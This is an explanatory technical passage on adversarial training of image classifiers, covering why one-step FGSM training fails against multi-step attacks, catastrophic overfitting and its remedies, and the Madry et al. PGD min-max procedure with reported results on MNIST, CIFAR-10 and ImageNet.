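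Kannan and colleagues came closer to separating the explanations by returning to Inception v3 and ImageNet and training on a mixture of clean and PGD images. Training took about six days, with 50 machines contributing to each update and three more in reserve. Unlike the earlier attempt, this one helped, but only very slightly. Accuracy under the strongest white-box attack they tried was 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the network from the 2016 procedure. A random start was therefore not enough to make a network of this size robust on ImageNet at a budget of 16. This is the result to expect if the original guess about model size is right, but an experiment on a single size of network cannot confirm it.

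## Why training on one-step attacks fails against multi-step attacks

Kurakin training protected the ImageNet network against one-step attacks but hardly at all against multi-step ones. Madry and colleagues got an even starker result on CIFAR-10 when they trained a wide network on FGSM images at a budget of 8. It scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD. The FGSM score nearly matches the 95.2% that the same design scores on clean images after ordinary training, so a test with FGSM alone would have made the network look almost perfectly robust.

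They found FGSM adequate for training at smaller budgets, where it finds much the same images as PGD. For the failure at larger budgets, researchers use four terms that are easy to confuse:

| Term | Meaning | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Label leaking | The attack gives away the correct label, so the network does better on attacked images than it should | Repeat the attack without using the correct label |
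| Degenerate minimum | Weights that make the one-step training loss small by making the attack weak | Compare the losses that one-step and multi-step attacks reach |
| Gradient masking | The gradients stop leading attacks to adversarial examples that still exist | See whether transfer attacks or random starts do more damage |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses during training | Run PGD at intervals during training |

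A degenerate minimum is a solution to an optimisation problem, gradient masking is a property of a network, and catastrophic overfitting is an event during training. One network can show all three. Researchers also use terms loosely. Mądry and colleagues, for example, call the whole failure of FGSM training label leaking, and attribute it to the narrow range of images that FGSM produces.

### Label leaking

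Kurakin and colleagues saw label leaking while comparing attacks, and it also appeared in a longer training run on FGSM images. At a budget of 16, that network scored 87.0% on FGSM images and 76.6% on clean ones. A network trained on step l.l. images scored 72.0% on step l.l. images and 77.3% on clean ones.

Kurakin et al. believe that the network can pick up the label from the attack because FGSM changes each image in one simple, predictable way. If FGSM tends to leave one pattern on dogs and another on cats, the network can learn to recognise the pattern and ignore the animal. They count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies the adversarial image built with the correct label but misclassifies the one built without it. They tested the earlier MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack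 caused many more errors than the leaks prevented.

For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the correct label in FGSM with the network's own top prediction. Training with this substitution gave only 40.0% accuracy on FGSM images at a budget of 16, little better than no adversarial training. Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, and also with multi-step attacks, presumably because the changes they make to images are more varied.

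A network can score higher on adversarial images than on clean ones even when the training attack does not use the correct label. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, applied Kurakin training to a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, using step l.l. throughout. The network scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images at a budget of 16. Training included no attack that used the correct label, so the network could not have learned the traces of one.

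Na and colleagues propose a different cause. In a smaller network trained the same way, they compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient further along the FGSM direction. At budgets between 1 and 3, the correlation between the two was slightly negative. Where that happens, continuing in the original direction lowers the loss, as it did earlier when FGSM stepped past the peak of the toy loss. They conclude that higher accuracy on attacked images is a natural result of one-step adversarial training. The evidence is thin, since the correlation is weak and comes from 128 images, but their explanation covers a result that the original account cannot.

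### How training can weaken the attack

Tramèr and colleagues had a more general version of this idea. Training on FGSM images tries to solve

minimise over θ: the average of L(θ, x_FGSM(θ), y)

The attacked image depends on the weights θ because FGSM uses the network's own gradient. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore make this loss small in two ways. In the solution everyone wants, no perturbation within the budget does much harm:

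L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

In the degenerate solution, harmful perturbations exist and FGSM misses them:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Take a single input again, with a budget of 1. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at d = 0, 0.1 at d = 1 and 5 at d = −1. If the slope at d = 0 is even slightly positive, FGSM moves to d = 1 and training records a loss of 0.1, but an attacker who moves to d = −1 gets a loss of 5.

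This argument proves only that degenerate solutions exist. Each training step holds the attacked pixels fixed, so it does not directly reward the network for weakening the next attack. Whether training ends up at such a solution is an empirical matter, and Tramèr and colleagues looked for signs of one in the Inception v3 network from the 2016 procedure:

| Measurement at a budget of 16 | Ordinary training | Kurakin training |
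|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio of step l.l. | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error rate, step l.l. | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error rate, random step and then step l.l. | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Error rate, iter. l.l. with two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The approximation ratio, which compares the loss that step l.l. reaches with the loss that an iterative attack reaches, fell by more than half. The one-step and multi-step perturbations also became almost unrelated. The gradient grew, so the loss around the images was not flat. It curved sharply close to each image, and the gradient there pointed in an unhelpful direction for an attack, which is a form of gradient masking.

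The random step in the table is a small addition to the attack. For a budget of 16, it first moves every pixel up or down by 8 at random, then computes the gradient at the new point and moves by another 8:

x′ = x + 8 · (a random sign for each pixel), then x_adv = x′ − 8 · sign(∇x′ L(θ, x′, y_LL))

The attack still needs only one gradient, yet it raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It raised the error rate more than two full gradient steps did, so the gradient at the clean image was a worse direction to step in than a random one. On the ordinary network, two gradient steps worked better, as expected.

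Training on one-step images made the attack produce easier images. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on an undefended Inception v4, which misclassified 39.2% of the step l.l. images built on the ordinary Inception v3 but only 31.1% of those built on the adversarially trained one. If the trained network had only learned to resist strong images, the images built on it should have fooled Inception v4 about as often.

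The masking can develop partway through a run. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM and recorded its loss under FGSM and PGD. After 4,000 training steps the two losses were close at a budget of 8, but by 60,000 steps the PGD loss was much higher. When they trained with PGD instead, the two losses stayed close throughout. They therefore proposed adding penalties to the training loss, including one on the distance between the network's outputs for FGSM and multi-step images.

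### Borrowing attacks from other networks

If a network can weaken attacks built on itself, one remedy is to build some attacks on other networks, whose gradients it cannot affect. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues still replaced half of each batch with step l.l. images, but they built each batch's images on a network chosen at random, either the current one or one of several already trained.

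This helped against transfer attacks. For Inception ResNet v2, a larger ImageNet network, the most damaging of 20 transferred attacks produced an error rate of 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after Kurakin training and 44.4% after ordinary training. The error rate on clean images was 20.2%, so the attack added only 6.8 percentage points. Inception v3 improved less, from 40.8% to 34.0%, and its clean error rate rose from 22.0% to 23.6%. Its gradients also became more useful, as its approximation ratio recovered from 7% to between 13% and 18%, depending on how many other networks were used.

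Under white-box attack, however, these networks had error rates about as high as after Kurakin training, both with iter. l.l. and with the randomised one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues also objected that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for them. Even the black-box protection held only against attackers similar to those in training, and Kannan and colleagues later overcame much of it by using a more robust network to build multi-step attacks.

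Na and colleagues had noticed that BIM images transfer well between networks trained by the same method. Their cascade adversarial training first trains one network on one-step attacks and builds BIM images on it. A second network then learns from those images along with step l.l. images built on itself. They also tried a penalty that pulls the network's internal representation of an attacked image towards that of the clean version. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were:

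| Training | Clean | FGSM, budget 16 | BIM, budget 2 | BIM, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin training | 92.3% | 95.2% | 59.4% | 9.2% |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% | 21.1% |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 33.4% |
| Cascade with penalty | 91.5% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 42.5% |

Accuracy against BIM rose as accuracy against FGSM fell, which fits the idea that much of the original FGSM accuracy came from a weakened attack. The gains are still modest. A budget of 4 is half the usual one for CIFAR-10, and even against the best network in the table, an optimisation-based attack with that budget failed on only 15 of 100 test images.

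### Free and fast adversarial training

The obvious alternative is to train on PGD, but this takes much more computation because every step of the attack needs a new gradient. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that avoids most of this extra computation by getting the gradients for both the weights and the pixels from one backward pass. The method uses the weight gradient to update the weights and the pixel gradient to update the perturbation, moving it by ε and clipping it to the budget.

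Free adversarial training updates the network's weights and the perturbation only once per backward pass, so it trains on each batch m times in a row and cuts the number of passes through the dataset by a factor of m. The perturbation carries over from one repetition to the next, and then to the following batch. With m = 8, a CIFAR-10 network reached 46.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack after 785 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training reached 45.8% but took 5,418 minutes, while ordinary training took 780. Fewer repetitions gave less robustness, with 33.9% accuracy at m = 2.

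Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbation did not start at zero. They went back to FGSM and gave it a random start:

δ = a random perturbation within the budget, then δ ← Clip{ δ + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x + δ, y)) }

The network then trains on x + δ. They tested several versions on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

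| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

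Wong and colleagues describe FGSM training with a random start as equally effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but Wong and colleagues' own PGD network did 4.6 points better than their best FGSM network. Their FGSM training reached 45% accuracy in about 6 minutes, while the original PGD code took 4,966 minutes to finish its run on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which cut PGD training to 17 minutes for the same target. The one-step attack itself made training a little under three times faster.

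Random-start FGSM training produced real robustness in at least one case small enough to check exactly. On two small MNIST networks with a perturbation budget of 0.1, a solver proved that 96.8% of test images were safe after this training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training on their own randomised attack, and their MNIST network got over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against PGD. Wong and colleagues traced the difference to the attack's random start and step size. The earlier attack took a random step of fixed size and then a half-sized gradient step, so each pixel changed by −ε, 0 or +ε. Training on it gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6% over ten runs on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Training with a uniform random start and a full step gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

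### The sudden collapse

Wong and colleagues found that the networks with zero accuracy under PGD in the CIFAR-10 table had become reasonably robust earlier in training. The networks then lost all of that robustness within a couple of passes through the data, while their accuracy on FGSM images kept improving. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. A short PGD test at the end of each pass can catch the drop. Stopping training at that point gave the version with no random start 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.1% accuracy on clean images because training ended early.

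Wong and colleagues thought the cause was a lack of variety. FGSM from the clean image moves every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on intermediate changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) by training on PGD images after pushing every pixel change out to −ε or +ε. Accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so intermediate changes were evidently unnecessary.

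They argue that the random start helps by making perturbations shorter. If a random perturbation already points partly the wrong way, a step of limited size cannot always carry each pixel to the edge of its interval. For d pixel values, they calculate a root-mean-square l2 length of

√d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With ε = 8, the formula gives a perturbation length of 6.5√d for a step of 8, 7.1√d for a step of 10, and 8√d for a step of 16. The last is the length of an ordinary FGSM perturbation, so both failures in the table used full-length perturbations. Shorter perturbations are less affected by the curvature that makes one-step attacks miss.

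If the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a step of 7 with no randomness and got 45.4% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a full step of 8, all with early stopping. The random start worked up to a budget of 9, but at 10 accuracy under PGD was zero. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, at larger budgets.

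To see what changed inside the network, they measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. A value of 1 means the loss is linear there, and a value near 0 means the two gradients are almost unrelated. In one FGSM run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass through the data. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. On this evidence, catastrophic overfitting is gradient masking that appears suddenly during training.

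"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" found the same collapse even in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The paper found no such filter in deep networks, so it proposed a general remedy called GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32, but made FGSM training about three times slower.

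The ImageNet results fit the pattern less well. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2 or 4. At a budget of 6, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three passes through the data, while plain FGSM did not. The reverse happened on CIFAR-10. The researchers did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet experiment with different random seeds.

### Recent explanations and remedies

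Researchers still don't agree on what triggers the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) recounts the view that random-start FGSM trains on perturbations of the maximum size when it should follow the adversarial direction. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. This resembles the original explanation of label leaking. These explanations may describe different parts of the same event, and a change that accompanies the collapse need not be its cause.

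*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies into methods that add randomness, methods that add a penalty to the loss, and methods that adapt the size of the attack step. N-FGSM, one of the simplest, draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget and does not clip the result. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that many fast methods can still collapse.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) used more than twenty methods to train the same network with the same settings. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8, averaged over three runs. FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations saved earlier in training, and NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images.

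| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| Free training | 44.3% | 33 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 44 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

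Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training, but this depends largely on which PGD row is used for comparison. The last row is fairer because their standard setup for the fast methods includes weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. The best one-step methods come within half a point of that row in less than half the time. The table also hides collapses, because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images. Even with this selection, random-start FGSM varied by more than five points between runs.

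The running average of the weights can stay robust even when the current weights collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training and saved both the current weights and their average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the current network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

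Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their collapsed ones. Along that line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. On this account, the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does little to bring them back. This differs from the explanation that the network collapses because collapsing lowers its loss. It is also hard to reconcile with the jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured, which should lower the loss considerably. Pan looked only at the batches around the collapse, so the loss may fall later.

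The proposed fix is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops too far. Pan added the reset to a one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, no runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, practically the same as for PGD training with weight averaging. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

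A method that trains on one-step attacks still needs to monitor its progress with an attack long enough to detect a collapse. During the collapse, measured accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network.

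## The Madry et al. procedure: minimising the worst-case loss

Kurakin and colleagues picked an attack and then measured how robust a network trained on it was. Madry and colleagues instead started with a quantity that is small only if a network resists every allowed perturbation, and then looked for a way to train networks to minimise it. The resulting procedure, Madry training for short, trains only on PGD images.

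### The objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

minimise ρ(θ) over θ, where ρ(θ) = E_(x,y)∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a perturbation. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, which in Madry et al.'s experiments is the l-infinity ball of radius ε. D is the distribution of labelled images from which both the training images and any later inputs are drawn, and E is the average over that distribution. So ρ(θ), the adversarial loss, is the average worst-case loss of a network with weights θ.

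The formula nests one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker's problem is the inner one, which is to find the allowed perturbation that maximises the loss on an image while the weights stay fixed. The defender's is the outer one, which is to find weights that make this worst-case loss small. Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.05 on clean images and 5 on the worst allowed versions of them, while network B has losses of 0.4 and 0.8. Network A is better by the standard of ordinary training, which considers only the clean loss, but network B is better under the min-max objective because its worst-case loss is lower.

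Unlike the Kurakin et al. loss, this one has no separate term for clean images. However, S includes the zero perturbation, so the worst-case loss on an image is never lower than its clean loss. A network with a very small ρ must therefore also do well on clean images.

Huang and colleagues point out that if L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the objective is the error rate under the strongest possible attack. This 0-1 loss has no useful gradient, so researchers train with a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy.

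A small ρ guarantees that perturbations in S can fool the network on only a small fraction of images. If the cross-entropy on an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the network classifies the image correctly. An image whose worst-case loss is below 0.69 is therefore classified correctly under every perturbation in S, including those found by future attacks. If the average worst-case loss over a set of images is v, at most a fraction v/0.69 of them can have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more. If v is 0.02, an attacker limited to S could fool the network on at most 2.9% of the images.

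This guarantee covers only the images over which the loss is averaged. The objective averages over all the images in D, but training uses a finite sample. A network can have a near-zero worst-case loss on every training image and still fail on new ones, which is roughly what happened on CIFAR-10. The guarantee also covers only the perturbations in S, so a network that resists small pixel changes may still fail on a rotated image.

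The guarantee also depends on finding the true maximum. PGD finds a perturbation with a high loss, but not necessarily the highest, so the loss recorded during training may be lower than the true maximum. In the 2017 abstract, Mądry and colleagues wrote of a guarantee that would protect against "any adversary". They changed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the 2018 conference version.

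### Where the objective came from

Statisticians were minimising worst-case losses long before adversarial training. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' entry *Abraham Wald* (2008), Wald introduced the principle of minimising the maximum risk, or expected loss, in a 1939 paper on statistical decisions. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald called the resulting decision rules minimax solutions and described their connection to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Wald's worst case ranges over unknown facts about where the data come from, whereas the worst case in adversarial training ranges over what an attacker might do to each image.

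Robust optimisation applies the same idea to problems whose data are imprecise. The data may lie anywhere in an "uncertainty set", and the aim is a solution that works for all of them. A case with single numbers shows what this does. Suppose we want a·x to be close to b, but the true value of a may differ from the measured one by up to γ. The worst possible error is

max over |Δ| ≤ γ of |(a + Δ)x − b| = |ax − b| + γ|x|

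Protecting against errors in the data is thus the same as adding a penalty for large x. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) discuss several such results for regression in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. They expected robust training to regularise neural networks too, and reported better accuracy on clean test data.

Mądry and colleagues credit three papers from 2015 with first writing the min-max objective explicitly for adversarial examples. The papers are by Shaham and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Lyu and Huang (*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*). Goodfellow and colleagues had already described their training method as a min-max problem, and they could solve the inner problem exactly for a linear classifier.

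For deep networks, the 2015 papers relied mainly on the linear approximation behind FGSM. If g_i is the gradient for pixel i, the worst-case loss under this approximation is

L(θ, x, y) + ε · (|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_n|)

This is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. Lyu and Huang developed a family of training methods from such penalties. Huang and colleagues used the approximation to build their perturbed batches, and also proposed a variant that perturbs the output of the network's lower layers instead of the pixels. All these methods share the weakness of one-step attacks.

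Shaham and colleagues came closest to the later procedure. Their algorithm alternates between perturbing a minibatch with the weights fixed and updating the weights on only the perturbed images. They thought that solving the inner problem fully at every update was impractical, so they took a single step, which they expected to double the training time. They also named projected gradient descent as a possible method.

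The objective, the fully adversarial batch and the suggestion of PGD were therefore all in print by the end of 2015. Mądry and colleagues added a multi-step attack for every batch, and showed that the inner problem is more tractable than it looks, because PGD runs from different starting points tend to reach similar losses. They also used larger networks and tested them with much stronger attacks than FGSM. The testing was as important as the training, because FGSM-trained networks do so badly under PGD.

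### The training loop

Madry training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a minibatch of m labelled images from the training set.
2. Move each image to a random point in its ball, by adding a random perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε.
3. Run PGD from that point for s steps, holding the weights fixed.
4. Discard the clean images and keep the attacked ones, each with its original correct label.
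5. Update the weights once, using only the attacked images: θ ← θ − η · (1/m) · Σ ∇θ L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i)
6. Go back to step 1.

Step 4 discards the clean images for this update only. They stay in the training set, and each time the loop draws one again, the attack starts from the clean version, so perturbations do not build up. Step 5 treats the perturbations δ_i as constants, as Kurakin training does. It isn't obvious that such an update lowers the worst-case loss, and the usual justification is a theorem by the mathematician John Danskin.

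Some descriptions of the procedure get step 4 wrong. In the introduction to *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) write that Mądry and colleagues train on standard data as well as adversarial examples. The algorithm they print a few pages later uses no clean images, which agrees with the original paper. Their algorithm leaves the choice of attack open. With FGSM it is essentially the one-step training of 2015, and with 40-step PGD it is the procedure Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST.

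Restarts make PGD a stronger attack on a finished network, because the weights are fixed and the attack succeeds on an image if any one restart does. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarts during training, which visits each image many times and uses a new random start each time. In *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Bhat, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained on 55,000 MNIST digits for 60,000 updates with 128 images each. Each digit was therefore attacked from about 140 starting points, although the weights changed between them. Running 20 restarts on each visit would multiply the attack's computation by 20, and the resulting images would be only slightly harder if different starts reach similar losses.

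The attacked images can come from slightly outdated weights. In experiments on MNIST, Bhat and colleagues put the images in a queue, so that the network trained on images built some number of updates earlier. Accuracy under attack stayed at about 90% with delays of up to 32 updates, but fell to around 5% with longer delays. At a delay of 64, the network still did well on the old images from the queue but failed on fresh ones, and the perturbations began to cycle, with a line segment sweeping back and forth across the digit. One such run recovered when they extended it from 60,000 updates to 300,000, but they could not explain why. Bhat et al. used this tolerance for delay to build attacks on several processors at once.

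### The two recipes and their cost

Mądry and colleagues used the following settings:

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, ε | 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale | 8 out of 255 |
| PGD steps, s | 40 | 7 |
| Step size | 0.01 | 2 |
| Furthest a pixel can travel | 0.4 | 14 |
| Network | Two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, then a layer of 1,024 units | A ResNet with layers ten times the usual width |
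| Cost relative to ordinary training | 41 times | 8 times |

The attack now covers the whole batch, so by the same count of passes as for Kurakin training, an update with s PGD steps takes 1 + s times as much computation as an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, seven attack passes and one training pass make this eight times, compared with 1.5 times for Kurakin training. Measured times are close to these estimates. Shafahi and colleagues' timings on CIFAR-10 work out at 6.9 times ordinary training. Bhat and colleagues put the MNIST recipe at roughly 40 times, or about four hours.

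Forty steps are more than MNIST needs. Bhat and colleagues tried training attacks with between 1 and 128 steps, doubling the number each time. Networks trained with 8 or more steps were practically indistinguishable, with about 98% clean accuracy and 89% to 91% under attack. The four-step network scored 99.98% against the attack it was trained on, which is higher than its clean accuracy should allow, but only 54.18% against four-step images built on the eight-step network. This suggests gradient masking, so four steps were too few and failed in much the same way as one step does. The eight-step network showed no sign of masking, scoring 93.88% against eight-step images built on itself and 94.26% against those built on the 128-step network.

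These results apply to an attack that takes larger steps when it takes fewer of them. Bhat and colleagues set the step size to 2.5 · ε/s for s steps, so the steps always add up to 2.5 times the budget ε. That is enough to move a pixel all the way across its interval, which the original recipes do not allow. With eight steps and parallel attacks on eight processors, they cut the four hours to nine minutes and kept about the same accuracy.

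### The 2017 results

The MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean test digits correctly. After ordinary training, the same design had scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. Mądry and colleagues reported these white-box results for the robust version at a budget of 0.3:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
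| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 steps | 94.0% |

Adding 19 restarts to the 40-step attack lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100. No transfer attack in the paper's tests brought the network's accuracy below 95%. Later attackers reduced the accuracy of the network in the public MNIST challenge to 88.00%, so the original estimate has held up quite well.

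On CIFAR-10, the wide network scored 87.3% on clean images, 45.8% under 20-step PGD at a budget of 8, and 46.8% under 30-step PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", though it was much higher than the 3.5% that the same design scored after ordinary training or the 0.0% it scored after training on FGSM. Adversarial training lowered the network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points, and the MNIST network's by only 0.4 points. Neither result fits the hope of Shaham and colleagues that robust training would improve clean accuracy.

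Both networks did far better on the images they had trained on, where Mądry and colleagues report 100% accuracy under PGD in the 2018 version. On CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training. As far as PGD could measure, the optimisation had worked about as well as possible, yet the network still misclassified half of the new images under this attack. A small adversarial loss on the training set therefore doesn't show that a network will be robust on new images.

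This seems to have changed the researchers' view of what should come next. In 2017, they expected higher-capacity networks to bring further progress on CIFAR-10. In 2018, they wrote instead about understanding how adversarial training works and what might complement it. A larger network can't improve on 100% training accuracy, although it might still do better on new images.

Cai and colleagues attribute the poor result to using a strong attack from the start, which they think makes the network overfit to that attack. They proposed a curriculum that begins with clean images and adds a PGD step whenever accuracy on held-out images stops improving. They reported that this saved training time but did not make the network more robust, which counts against their explanation. They then mixed weaker attacks into each batch and rounded every pixel to one of 16 levels before classification, and reported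 an increase from 46.18% to 69.27% on CIFAR-10. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which makes gradient attacks harder to run, and other researchers had already broken defences that used rounding alone. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that the curriculum itself helps.

### Network size

A robust classifier may need a more complicated boundary between classes than an ordinary one. Take three points on a plane: two from class A at (0, 1) and (4, 1), and one from class B at (2, 0). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. Now let an attacker move each point by up to 0.6 in each coordinate, so that each point can reach anywhere in a square box. The A points can drop to a height of 0.4 and the B point can rise to 0.6, so the line no longer separates the classes, and no other straight line does either. The three boxes do not overlap, so a boundary that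 bends upwards over the B box and back down on either side still separates them. A network has to be large enough to represent this bend.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a series of networks. The smallest had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a layer of 64 units, and each later one was twice as large, up to the size of the main MNIST network. Small networks that could learn to classify digits with ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

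This collapse makes sense under the min-max objective, which gives no credit for ordinary accuracy unless it survives the attack. A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3, on every image, and no perturbation can raise it. Suppose the best boundary that a small network can represent gives a clean loss of 0.1 but a worst-case loss of 5. The constant answer then has the lower worst-case loss, even though it is right only about one time in ten.

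On CIFAR-10 there were two sizes, a standard ResNet and the version with layers ten times as wide. With Madry training, they obtained these results:

| Measurement | Standard | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on PGD training images | 1.11 | 0.0218 |
| Clean test accuracy | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Test accuracy, FGSM | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| Test accuracy, PGD with 20 steps | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Test accuracy, PGD transferred from an independent copy | 57.7% | 64.2% |

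The wide network reduced the adversarial training loss by a factor of about 50, from 1.11 to 0.0218. If PGD had found the true maximum for each training image, the lower loss would guarantee that an attacker could fool the network on at most 3.1% of those images, while the higher loss would guarantee no limit. With ordinary training, the standard network's loss was 0.00357, slightly lower than the wide network's, so the extra capacity was needed only for the attacked images.

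Test accuracy improved much less. The wide network gained 7.9 points on clean images but only 2.1 under 20-step PGD. It gained 6.5 points against transferred images, also less than on clean ones, so the transfer attack reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced the standard network's. Mądry and colleagues conclude that capacity is crucial for robustness. Their experiments support this well for fitting the training images, and the collapse on MNIST shows that the method fails below a minimum network size. For robustness on new CIFAR-10 images, the evidence from these two networks is modest. The extra width mostly reduced the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training, from 13.3 points to 7.9.

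### What the MNIST network learned

The MNIST network is small enough that Mądry and colleagues could look at most of its weights. A filter in the first layer normally computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a small patch, subtracts a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. In the robust network, only 3 of the 32 filters did anything, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Its output therefore depended on one pixel value x:

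output = max(0, αx − β)

This is a thresholding filter. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a black pixel, whose value is 0, gives an output of 0. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise the pixel to 0.3, but the output is still 0, so the perturbation doesn't reach the second layer. The same is true of any pixel with a value below β − ε, here 0.2. White pixels are less well protected, because lowering one from 1 to 0.7 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.2, and that change reaches the later layers.

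Most of an MNIST image is black background, so these filters remove most of what an attacker can do. In the linear explanation of adversarial examples, many tiny changes add up over hundreds of pixels, but here the changes to the background contribute nothing. The filters may also explain why the network's accuracy held up at every budget up to the 0.3 used in training and then dropped sharply just beyond it. This would happen if the thresholds were set just high enough to block changes of that size.

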